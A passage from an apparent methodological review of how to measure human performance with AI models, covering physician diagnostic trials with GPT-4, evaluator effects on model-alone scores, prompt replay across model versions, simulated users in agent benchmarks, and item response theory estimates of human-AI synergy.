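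The four interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead, and each of them beat it individually. The checker was counted as accurate when its five suggestions included the diagnosis that the user later reported from a health professional. Because users were assigned to versions at random, the difference is good evidence that better questioning recovers information that users would otherwise leave out. But Breda and colleagues scored the model's diagnosis and not what the user concluded from it, so they did not measure the larger loss that Bean and colleagues found between the model's suggestion and the person's final answer.

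### Doctors with GPT-4

Medical knowledge does not guarantee that people will use a model well. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All the physicians had their usual resources, and half also had GPT-4. Markers who did not know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. They gave credit for plausible alternatives, for findings that supported or counted against each one, and for sensible next steps.

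The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The estimated uplift was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit for these physicians, but a useful one remains possible. GPT-4's solo score is also uncertain. It came from three runs on the six cases, and its estimated 16-point lead over the physicians without GPT-4 has a confidence interval from 2 to 30.

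The order suggests that the physicians had a strong adviser and made little use of it. All 22 physicians in the GPT-4 group whose transcripts survived had at least tried it. Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompts would help, and their trial deliberately gave no training in writing them. Physicians who used such models more than once a month gained an estimated 5 points, but the interval, from −7 to 16, is too wide to show whether they gained at all. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that the trial did not test the proposed explanations, which also include physicians sticking to their first impressions and dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted them. Trials that train physicians before testing them address the prompting explanation more directly.

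A companion trial, described in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, had a more encouraging result. In it, 92 physicians answered questions about how to manage patients in five cases, again with or without GPT-4. The GPT-4 group scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* notes that the group still did not outscore GPT-4 alone. The two trials used different tasks and marking schemes, so their results do not establish that GPT-4 is more useful for treatment than for diagnosis.

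In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) reused the diagnostic cases but changed how physicians worked with the model. A facilitator showed each of 70 physicians how to paste the whole case into a version of GPT-4 that the team had set up for the purpose. Some physicians saw the model's opinion before they formed their own. The rest answered first, pasted in their answers, and received a comparison of the two opinions with comments on where they differed.

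Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who saw it second averaged 82%. Without AI, physicians scored 75%, about the same as in the earlier trial. GPT-4 alone scored 90% according to the abstract and 87% according to the results section, and neither group differed reliably from it. The gap between the pair and the model was between 2 and 8 points, down from 16 in the earlier trial.

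The new way of working may not account for the whole improvement, because the physicians were different people, a year had passed, and the team had changed the prompt, the demonstration and the presentation of the advice all at once. The 75% is also the first attempt of the physicians who later revised their answers with the AI, so some of their 6.8-point gain may come from a second look at the case. The trial does show that a large gap between model and pair is not a fixed property of doctors or of GPT-4.

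The model's opinion may not have been independent either. Everett and colleagues told the model to analyse the case before considering the physician's answer, but they saw signs in the transcripts that the answer influenced it anyway. A model that repeats the physician's first guess only appears to offer a second opinion. The model-alone score can't reveal this problem because the model doesn't see a physician's answer when it works alone.

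Recording answers before and after advice shows more of what the operator does. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians improved their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When they judged that a cited source supported the model's answer, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time and resisted incorrect advice 35% of the time. Otherwise, the rates were 34% and 92%. The physicians rated the sources themselves, so some may have found a source convincing because they already believed the answer. Still, the figures suggest that persuading doctors to trust a model more would lead them to accept more correct advice but also to make new errors.

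Less experienced operators can gain far more than these physicians did. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial of 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were correct and none of the others were. Goh's physicians had less room to improve because they scored 74% without a model, though on a different scale.

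The three-way design becomes harder to use as trials move closer to practice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial with 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. The outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 2.2% of patients with the AI and 2.0% without it. The adjusted comparison slightly favoured the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. A language model can't examine or treat a patient, so the trial had no model-alone score. Without one, readers can't tell whether the software had little to offer or the clinicians made little use of it.

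### The evaluator as a hidden operator

A model tested alone also has an operator, the person who writes the prompt, decides which facts go into it and sets the answer format. In these trials that person was the evaluator, who had more time and knew more about the test than any participant.

Goh and colleagues revised their prompt repeatedly, following published advice on prompt design, and then used it for every case. Clinicians had already collected and summarised the relevant facts. Bean and colleagues gave each model the complete scenario and asked for the condition and the level of care separately, because the models were less likely to follow the answer format when asked both questions together. These are sensible ways to find out what a model knows, but they also take skill, so part of the gap between 92% and 76%, or between 94.9% and 34.5%, comes from the difference between two operators.

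Patients face a different task. Participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues read a scenario and decided what to pass on, but a real patient has no scenario to work from. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) calls the distance between a vague complaint and a problem that a clinician can work with the "preformulation gap". It cites a classic study in which doctors' diagnoses, based on the referral letter and the interview, matched the finally accepted diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. If so much of diagnosis depends on the interview, a test that begins with a finished summary leaves out much of the work.

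Hua and colleagues illustrated the gap in July 2026 by testing three models on four scripted patients whose first messages sounded harmless. One patient blames vomiting on food poisoning and only later mentions diabetes and a skipped dose of insulin. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. A short instruction to ask first reduced this to none, but was less successful at getting the models to ask the right questions. Only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply when given the instruction, and none did without it. Four scripts are too few to estimate how often the problem occurs, but the test shows that recent models can still leave the patient to decide what is relevant.

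The evaluator can also make a model look worse than it is. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, objected that Ramaswamy's team had made the model choose one of four letters and had not let it ask questions. They tried a similar format on five newer models. In an asthma emergency, GPT-5.2 gave the right answer in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers rose from 0 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

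A different version of the test reversed the advantage. With the exact prompts that Ramaswamy and colleagues had released, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 versions of the asthma case, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7. The evaluator's wording thus helped one model and hurt another, so operator and model interacted even in a test without participants. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself, and they used language models to write the scenarios and classify the free-text answers. Across all 17 of their scenarios, natural messages improved results by only 6.4 points on average. The large swings on single cases still show that a model-alone score is not a neutral baseline, or even a reliable upper limit.

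Researchers can reduce the problem by matching the two conditions more closely. Everett and colleagues took their model-alone score from the model's first replies to cases that participants had pasted in, so the cases and set-up prompt were the same as for the physicians who saw the model's opinion first. The remaining gap of 2 to 5 points for that group mostly reflects what the physicians did with the advice. A trial with patients would also need to score the model's own conclusion when it has only what the patient told it. If that score is far below the score on the complete case, the developer should improve how the model questions patients. If it is high and patients still choose badly, better questions won't help much, and the developer should change how the model presents its conclusion.

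## Holding the human side fixed: replayed prompts and simulated users

A model-alone score replaces the participant with the evaluator. Researchers can also keep an operator in the test and hold that operator's side constant while they change the model. One way is to replay people's recorded inputs on a different model, which preserves what real people typed but can't show how they would have reacted to a different answer. Another is to have a simulated user, normally a language model playing a part, act as the operator for every model under test. The simulated user can react to each model's answers, though not necessarily as a person would.

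### Splitting the gain from a better model

People change how they use a model when the model improves. If a new model follows detailed instructions that the old one ignored, they will start to write more detailed instructions. A trial that gives the old model to one group and the new model to another therefore measures the better model and the changed prompts together. Replay separates them by adding a third score, the new model's result on the prompts that people wrote for the old one:

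Model effect = (new model, old prompts) − (old model, old prompts)

Prompting effect = (new model, new prompts) − (new model, old prompts)

The two effects add up to the whole gain. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) measured them in two preregistered online experiments, reported in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. The 3,750 participants wrote nearly 37,000 prompts for image generators. The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote the prompt first. Participants did not know which version they had.

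In the first experiment, each participant tried to reproduce one of 15 target images. In the second, each designed a logo for an imaginary organisation, such as a family brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. Participants had up to 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and those whose best image ranked in the top fifth earned a bonus worth twice the base payment.

The same prompt can produce different pictures, so the team generated ten images from every prompt in the copying task and averaged their similarity to the target. They measured similarity with CLIP, a neural network that places similar images close together in a numerical space. The logos had no target to compare against, so the team had GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, pick the better of two logos in nearly 21 million pairings, and used a statistical model to turn its choices into scores.

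| | Copying an image | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Whole gain from DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 | 0.8075 |
| Model effect | 0.0084 (51%) | 0.748 (92.7%) |
| Prompting effect | 0.0079 (48%) | 0.0577 (7.2%) |
| New prompts on the old model, compared with old prompts | +0.0020 | −0.0125 |

The shares don't add up to exactly 100% because the researchers estimated each effect in a separate regression. In both experiments, people with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts about 24% longer than people with DALL-E 2. The changed prompts produced a detectable benefit only in the copying task. Jahani and colleagues conclude that adapting prompts matters a great deal when the task has a fixed goal and much less when it is open-ended.

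The effect of prompting differed less between the tasks than its percentage share of the gain did. The whole gain was about 0.19 standard deviations for copying and 0.57 for logos, so the prompting effect was roughly 0.09 for copying and 0.04 for logos, and these estimates are too imprecise to tell apart. The model effect differed far more, at about 0.10 for copying and 0.53 for logos. Prompting's share of the gain in logos was therefore small largely because DALL-E 3 was so much better at logos.

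Replay also measures the model effect more precisely than the prompting effect. The same prompts run on both models, so differences between people cancel out of the model effect. The prompting effect compares prompts from two different groups of people, which random assignment balances only on average. In the copying task, the prompting effect had a p-value of 0.024, which implies a confidence interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015. The best estimate of prompting's share is about half, but the true share could be far from that.

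Another weakness of the logo scores is that they reflect a language model's preferences. The team asked people to judge about 19,000 pairs, but for many briefs the human judges disagreed too much to provide a stable standard.

When people were copying a target, having GPT-4 automatically rewrite their prompts before they reached the image model removed 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3 (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). GPT-4 often added details that made the description fuller without bringing the image closer to the target, and participants couldn't see that it had added them. For logos, rewriting raised the benefit by 3.2%, an amount that chance could easily explain. Evaluators comparing two products need to know whether either one rewrites prompts, because some of what looks like model capability, or the lack of it, may come from the rewriting.

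Both image models are now old, and the percentages describe a single upgrade on two tasks, but the method is still useful. An evaluator who keeps the prompts from a trial can run them on each new model without recruiting anyone. Companies sometimes change a model without changing its name, so the evaluator also needs to rerun the prompts on the original model. Jahani and colleagues replayed the copying prompts several weeks after the trial, and they regenerated the original images at the same time to avoid mistaking such a change for an effect. This is possible only while the old model is still available.

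### The order problem

The split also depends on which change the analyst makes first. Take these invented scores:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompts | 50 | 56 |
| New prompts | 51 | 64 |

The whole gain is 14 points. An analyst who changes the model first, as Jahani and colleagues do, attributes 6 points (56 − 50) to the model and 8 (64 − 56) to the prompts. An analyst who changes the prompts first attributes 1 point (51 − 50) to the prompts and 13 (64 − 51) to the model. With the same four scores, the model's share is 43% in the first order and 93% in the second. Averaging the two orders gives 9.5 points for the model and 4.5 for the prompts.

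The disagreement comes from an interaction between the model and the prompts. Alone, the new model adds 6 points and the new prompts add 1, and another 7 appear only when the two are combined (64 − 56 − 51 + 50). Each order assigns those 7 points to whichever change comes second. Averaging the orders divides the points equally, but there is no more reason to treat that split as the true answer. Reporting all four scores is more informative.

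The split between prompting and model also depends on the order of the changes in the copying experiment. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 improved results by only 0.0020 when the researchers ran them on DALL-E 2, an amount they could not distinguish from zero. Changing the prompts first would therefore attribute about 12% of the gain to prompting and about 88% to the model. Averaging the two orders would give roughly 30% and 70%. The claim that half the gain came from prompting holds only if the model changes first. For logos, the order hardly matters because over 90% of the gain is attributed to the model either way.

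Jahani and colleagues also offer a simple theory of why people adapt. Output quality is

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

where θ is the model's capacity, s is the person's skill at prompting and x is the effort they put in. If each unit of effort costs k, the best amount of effort is ln(θs/k)/(θs). This formula fits the experiment badly. The researchers assume that k is close to zero, and in that case a better model calls for less effort. With s = 1 and k = 0.01, for example, doubling θ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the best effort from 12.9 to 7.8, which would make the prompting effect negative. In the experiments people wrote longer prompts, and in the copying task their prompts got better results. Jahani and colleagues describe the formula as illustrative, and the decomposition doesn't rely on it, since it uses only measured scores.

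Which order is useful depends on the decision. When a firm upgrades its software, its staff will at first use the new model with their old habits, and any benefit from new habits will come later, so changing the model first matches what will happen. A firm considering a prompt-writing course for the model it already has should look at the 1 point. A safety evaluator who replays an old misuse trial on a new model measures the 56 points but misses the 8 that people would gain as they learned to use it. Such replays tend to understate what the new model offers. They can even show a decline when the model has improved, because prompts that suit one version sometimes fail on the next.

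### Why conversations are harder to replay

The image model in these experiments treated each prompt as new, and participants knew this, so every prompt had to make sense by itself. With most chatbots, a message can depend on earlier replies. For example, a programmer's third recorded message might be "the second fix works, but now the login page is blank". If the new model offered only one fix, or asked a question instead, that message makes no sense as a reply, and the evaluator is scoring the model on a broken conversation. The mismatch tends to grow with every turn, and it can be worst for a model that would have solved the task in its first reply.

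Even separate prompts are influenced by earlier attempts. Someone's tenth prompt to DALL-E 2 reflects the nine images DALL-E 2 had already drawn, and may dwell on a detail that DALL-E 3 would have got right without being told. Jahani and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, and say their replay can't show which changes to a prompt produced the gain.

An evaluator with recorded conversations can replay only the opening messages, or replay everything up to a chosen point and score the next reply. Both methods keep the human input real, but neither shows whether the person would have finished the task. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) combines replay with simulation. It restarts a recorded session between a programmer and a coding agent from a chosen message, using other agents, and has a simulated version of that programmer write the remaining messages. The real programmer then reads three of these replays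 side by side, marks each simulated message and ranks the agents.

Some participants found that their simulated selves wrote longer or more formal messages than they did, or kept insisting on something they would have let go. Participants can notice such differences better than a stranger can, because they know what they wanted from the session. They can still be wrong about how they would have replied to an agent they never used.

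### A simulated customer who has to act

In a fully simulated test, a language model plays the user from the first message. A widely used example is τ-bench, in which the simulated user is a shop or airline customer who talks to the agent but takes no other action. The AI agent under test has to change an order or a booking while following the company's rules, and the test software checks whether the database ends up in the right state.

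*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone helpdesk where the customer also has to act. The agent can look up the account but can't see or touch the phone, so it has to get the customer to read out the status bar or turn off airplane mode. The simulated customer has its own controls for an imitation phone. The team generated 2,285 tasks by combining small faults and used a balanced set of 114.

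Barres and colleagues ran the agents in three modes to find out why they failed:

- Default: the agent has to work out the solution and guide the customer through it.
- No-User: the agent receives a written summary of the problem and the criteria for success, and operates the phone itself.
- Oracle Plan: the agent receives the correct sequence of steps but still has to get the customer to carry out some of them.

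An agent that fails in No-User mode can't solve the problem even with full control. An agent that succeeds in No-User mode but fails in Default mode has trouble working through another party. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the helpdesk tasks in Default mode, 18 percentage points less than in No-User mode. The drop was 25 points for o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model trained to reason at length. Both models did better with the Oracle Plan than in Default mode, and o4-mini gained more.

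Coordination therefore accounts for a large part of the failures, but probably not for all of the 18- and 25-point drops. In No-User mode the agent also gets a clear account of the problem, which a customer may not provide. Mistakes by the simulated customer may also have caused some of the drop. Human annotators found such mistakes in 16% of the helpdesk conversations they checked, including 6% where the mistake prevented the agent from succeeding. In the shop and airline tasks, where the simulated customer has only written instructions, the error rates were 40% and 47%. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower helpdesk rate to the imitation phone, which limits what the customer can do and determines what the customer sees.

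On tasks that needed more steps, the gap between No-User and Default narrowed from 30 or 40 points to less than 20. Success in Default mode was already close to zero once a task needed more than seven actions and could hardly fall further, so the narrower gap doesn't show that coordination gets easier.

The team also varied the customer. The "easy" customer was a patient 41-year-old office administrator who was comfortable with a phone. The "hard" one was a 64-year-old retired librarian who became flustered and gave information only when asked. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. When the simulator had no character description, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse, so a simulated user without a description is apparently not an average user. Barres and colleagues concede that their test does not explicitly model the gap between an expert and a novice, so the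 two characters do not form a scale of operator proficiency.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

Simulated customers can be checked by replacing them with people and keeping everything else the same. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* for all 165 shop and airline tasks in τ-bench. They recruited 451 people to play the customers and compared them with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of cases with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose language models, and reached 77.8% with some of them.

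Differences in the conversations may explain this. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's messages. Simulators tended to give names and order numbers at once, while people waited for the agent to ask. When something went wrong, people complained and simulators more often tried another approach. Zhou and colleagues call the result an "easy mode" for the agent.

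More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users. The agent did worse with four models that other researchers had trained to behave like users or play characters than it did with people, apparently because those models followed the task instructions poorly. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to correct the faults they had found. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and it became worse at predicting when the agent would succeed with people. The experiment covered only 50 tasks, so better prompts may still work.

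In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users understated the agent's success with people on some tasks and overstated it on others. They gave 18 of the shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with GPT-4o as the agent. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulated user but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user, it succeeded 39% of the time with Americans. The two rates differed by an average of 15.1 points across the six levels, even though the overall rates were close, at 45.2% with Americans and 50% with the simulated user.

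Some of the discrepancy on the hardest tasks arises because the team defined difficulty by the number of successes in five runs with the simulated user. A task may have had no successes in those runs by chance, and the success rate with people could only be zero or higher. This can't explain why success rates on the moderately difficult tasks were higher with the simulated user than with people.

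The simulator also imitated some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A company that tested only with the simulator would not learn that its agent served one group of customers worse.

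Seshadri and colleagues then read 45 failed conversations with real users and 45 with simulated users, and judged who was at fault. They blamed the user in 62.2% of the failures with real users and 40% of those with simulated users. They blamed the agent in 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. Testing with simulated users would therefore give a different split between operator error and model error than testing with real ones. The exact percentages are open to argument because the researchers made these judgements themselves, but the difference is large.

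It is also hard to simulate an ignorant user with a language model, because the model knows more than the person it is playing. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites studies in which simulated participants answered more accurately than people and simulated pupils showed a "curse of knowledge". The simulated user in *ChatBench* likewise failed to reproduce human mistakes and greatly overestimated how well people would do with the AI. Training it on real conversations about 237 of the questions brought its results on the other 159 closer to those of real users. This training requires a human trial first, and an evaluator would need to check that it still works when the model under test changes.

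In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients' results did not predict where real participants failed.

### When a simulated user can rank models

If a simulated user raises every model's score by 10 points, the models still rank in the right order, because the simulated user's general proficiency cancels out of the comparison, as a person's does. But a simulated user may also work better with one model than with another, and this interaction does not cancel out. Suppose assistant A gives excellent answers to complete questions, while assistant B is better at asking for missing information. With real users, A scores 55 and B scores 65. With a simulated user that volunteers everything, A might score 80 and B 75, which reverses the order.

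Running the simulation thousands of times reduces the noise but does not change the interaction. One simulated user is one operator, so it has the weakness that Brennan calls "the problem of one". The studies by Zhou and colleagues and by Seshadri and colleagues can't show how large the interaction usually is, because each used only one agent to compare people with simulators. They show that simulated scores are wrong, but not whether simulated rankings are also wrong.

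Changing the simulator gives a partial test. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a technical report on an open model, ran four models on τ²-bench with three different simulated users. One model's score on the shop tasks rose from 57.0 to 80.7 when Claude Sonnet 5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer. The rankings changed less. All four models kept their order on the helpdesk tasks, and Rufus-Air came first on the shop tasks with every simulator, although its lead was only 0.2 points with one of them. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same simulated user, but a clear lead within one paper may well hold up with a different simulator.

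Simulators can share a fault, so agreement between them is limited evidence that they are accurate. *EIBench* (2026), which tests how models handle upset people, ranked models using simulators from two companies. It left each simulator's own model out of that simulator's ranking to avoid self-scoring. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, but only 0.82 and 0.70 with a ranking by human judges. A few models moved several places between the simulator and human rankings, apparently because people gave more weight than the simulators did to whether a model placed itself on the user's side, with phrases such as "let's figure this out together".

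Comparisons with human judgements in other fields have had mixed results. *AutoSim* (2026) used a simulated user to rank 14 conversational search systems and compared the ranking with one by NIST, the American standards institute. The rank correlation was 0.65, which means the two rankings put roughly 75 of the 91 pairs in the same order. Among the six systems closest in quality, they agreed on only about 10 of 15 pairs in the 2023 data, but on 14 of 15 in the 2024 data. The simulator put NIST's third-ranked system tenth. It could separate good systems from poor ones, but was unreliable at ordering systems of similar quality.

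The results were better in *InterviewPlayground* (2026), which tests AI systems that interview people. Simulated and human studies of the same interviewers on the same topics correlated at 0.74 or above on 10 of 12 measures. These measures are averages over whole interviews, so a simulator can do well without reproducing any individual's replies. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), simulators given a profile of the user's background and writing style reached a correlation of 0.7 with human ratings of maths tutors and writing assistants.

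A simulated user that passes for human may still judge models poorly. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared simulated and real users in coding sessions and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, so the simulated messages looked natural. *SimEval-IR* (2026), a study of search engines, tested whether simulators that look natural also rank systems correctly. A common test of human-likeness, in which a classifier tries to tell simulated sessions from real ones, correlated at only 0.09 with the accuracy of the rankings. One crude simulator that ignored whether search results were relevant produced plausible click patterns but poor rankings.

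Task scores are just as unreliable for detecting a faulty simulator. *UserProxyBench* (2026) kept one GPT-5.5 agent fixed and changed only the simulated user, and the agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. In about a quarter of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated user failed a separate check of its behaviour. The most common failure was giving information away too early, which barely affected the agent's score. In another case, the simulated user said it was turning off airplane mode but never did, and the agent still passed.

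Transcripts may not reveal that a simulator favours certain models. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) deliberately introduced such favouritism. The favoured agents' scores and ranks changed substantially, but the available measures of conversational behaviour hardly changed. To detect this, an evaluator has to look at each agent's results separately and compare the ranking with one from another source.

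Simulated users are most useful for discarding weak models, comparing very different versions of a product, and finding faults cheaply. Their results are most likely to mislead when the models are close, when one model belongs to the same family as the simulator, or when the models differ mainly in how well they question people. This last difference matters in medicine, where Breda and colleagues found that a symptom checker did better when it interviewed its users. A simulated patient that listed every symptom at the start would have hidden much of that advantage.

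Simulated users are also poor evidence of absolute performance, such as whether novices with a given model can complete a dangerous task. The errors in τ-bench went in both directions, so an evaluator can't treat a simulated result even as a safe upper limit.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes both easy and hard cases. The human check has to include several agents, because a ranking can't be checked with only one. It should also include the pairs of agents that the simulator could barely separate, since it is most likely to have misordered those. If people rate as well as converse, the evaluator can tell which part of the simulation is at fault. *PRISM-X* (2026) has a useful design for this, in which simulated users rank the models once after reading real people's conversations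 and once after holding their own. If only the second ranking differs from the human one, the likely fault is in how the simulated users converse. If both differ, their judgement is suspect too.

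## Crossing people with models and estimating each one's ability

To learn how much results depend on the operator, researchers have to test many people and give each of them several models, so that skill with one model isn't mistaken for general skill. Economists had a similar problem working out who makes a team of people succeed, and they dealt with it by moving people between teams.

### Team players

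Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, tested 255 people individually on three kinds of problem: remembering words, pictures and stories; finding the highest point of an unknown function by trying inputs; and completing patterns of shapes. They then randomly assigned people to teams of three to solve new problems of the same kinds. Each person worked in three or four teams over two visits.

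The researchers predicted each team's score from its members' individual scores and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. A single difference is weak evidence about any one member, because a team that beats its prediction may have been lifted by one person, or its three members may have got on unusually well. But if one member's next two or three teams, with different teammates, also beat their predictions, that member is the likely cause. A person's team-player index is the average difference across their teams.

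A person one standard deviation higher on the index raised a team's performance by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% of the effect of individual skill at the task. The index correlated at 0.16 with scores on a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes, and hardly at all with IQ.

With so few teams per person, the index is too noisy to identify the best team players. It mainly shows that people differ. The pre-registered check on a new code-breaking task gave even that finding only partial support, because the result was positive but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.185). An unplanned version of the check, based on whether a team contained anyone with a high index, gave p = 0.041. The method also needs good measures of individual skill. If someone's memory is better than their test score suggests, their teams will do better than predicted and they will look like a good team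 player. When Weidmann and Deming allowed for this measurement error in different ways, the effect ranged from about 0.11 to 0.16.

An evaluator can use the same method with AI models as the teammates. The evaluator first scores each person and each model working alone. Each person then works with several models in random order, and the evaluator looks for people who keep beating the results predicted from the solo scores, whichever model they use. Such a study will usually measure the models much more precisely than the people, because hundreds of people can work with each model, while a person can try only a few models before getting tired. By the same calculation, a model whose users keep beating their predictions is a good assistant, even if its own score is modest.

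### Item response theory

These predictions go wrong if some people get harder questions than others. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating people's abilities and questions' difficulties together. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. Someone with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0, because 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. On a question of difficulty 2 their chance is 27%, and on one of difficulty 1 it is 50%. Fuller versions add a minimum chance for multiple-choice questions, since someone who knows nothing will still get a quarter of four-option questions right.

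The prediction depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every prediction the same, so the scale has no natural zero. To put two studies on the same scale, the analyst needs some people or questions that appear in both, or an assumption about how the two groups of people compare.

One simple way to bring in AI is to give each person a second ability, κ, for questions they answer with a model:

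P = 1 / (1 + e^−(κ + m − b))

Here m is what the model adds for an average user. If one number per person predicts their answers in both conditions equally well, κ is unnecessary. If κ improves the predictions, some people are better or worse with AI than their solo results suggest.

The curve also affects who seems to benefit. Suppose a model raises everyone's ability by 1 on the ability scale. Someone with a 50% chance of answering correctly rises to 73%, while someone at 88% rises only to 95%. The weaker person gains about three times as many percentage points, although both people's ability rose by the same amount.

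### A separate ability with AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used item response theory to estimate each person's ability when working alone and when working with AI. In their data, 667 people answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. According to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*, people alone answered about 56% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%.

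Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23. The models were 32 points apart when working alone, but their users' gains differed by only 6. People with lower ability gained the most, but people with higher ability still got the best results. An equal rise in everyone's ability could produce this pattern, as in the example of 50% and 88%, so the percentages alone don't show that weaker users got more out of the models.

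The evidence for two abilities comes from comparing a statistical model that includes both with a model that includes only one. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that the two-ability model scored 50.9 higher on expected log predictive density, a measure of how much probability a model gives to answers it has not seen. The improvement is about five times its standard error of 10.2, but if each participant gave at least 12 answers, it made the average answer less than 1% more probable. Two abilities can also be closely correlated even when they are statistically distinct.

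Perspective-taking, or "theory of mind", seemed to distinguish people who were good with AI. It is the ability to work out what someone else knows and thinks. In Riedl and Weidmann's analysis, it predicted people's success with AI but not their success when working alone. Northeastern University reports that some participants opened with "Help me answer this question" and did not include the question. Others told the chatbot how much mathematics they knew and what kind of explanation they wanted.

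Riedl and Rosas go further, claiming that access to AI provides no benefit when theory of mind is zero. Their estimate is −0.07, but its interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70. Taken as a shift on the logistic scale, 0.70 would move someone from 50% to 67%, which is a substantial benefit. Since participants gained a lot on average, a score of zero must be well below the typical participant's score, in a range with little data.

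### Whose data?

The data very probably come from *ChatBench*, which used the same two models and the same subject areas, and also had participants answer a few questions alone before chatting with one of the models. In *ChatBench*, GPT-4o's users scored 5 or 9 points higher than Llama's, depending on whether they had to try each question first, which fits the 6-point difference in gains. *ChatBench* had 650 participants in its main study and 810 including pilots. Neither number matches Riedl and Weidmann's 667, but they may have taken all 810 and excluded some.

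How to interpret the second ability depends on the design of *ChatBench*. *ChatBench* drew 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models, and randomly assigned each participant one of the two models. Everyone answered three questions alone and then nine with the chatbot. About half also attempted each of the nine before consulting it.

If these are the data, nobody used both models, so the second ability is a person's ability with either GPT-4o or Llama, including any knack for that one model. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the part of a result specific to a pairing can't be identified when each person has only one AI partner. Random assignment and shared questions still make the comparison between the two models fair for this group of people, but they can't show whether the people who did well with Llama would also have done well with GPT-4o.

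The design has two smaller weaknesses. For people who answered only three solo questions, the estimate of solo ability is rough, because someone with a true success rate of 60% will get at most one of three right about 35% of the time. The solo questions also always came first, so people would appear better with AI if they warmed up during the session and worse if they tired.

*ChatBench* recorded answers, confidence, conversations and feedback, whereas Weidmann and Deming gave participants a separate test of social perception. If perspective-taking with AI is inferred from what participants typed, it overlaps with prompting skill, because telling the chatbot what it needs to know is both good perspective-taking and good prompting. The link between perspective-taking and performance with AI would then be real but less surprising than it sounds. To support Riedl's comment to Northeastern University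 that there is "no special AI skill", a study would need to measure social skill separately and test it against practice with chatbots.

### What the pair has to beat

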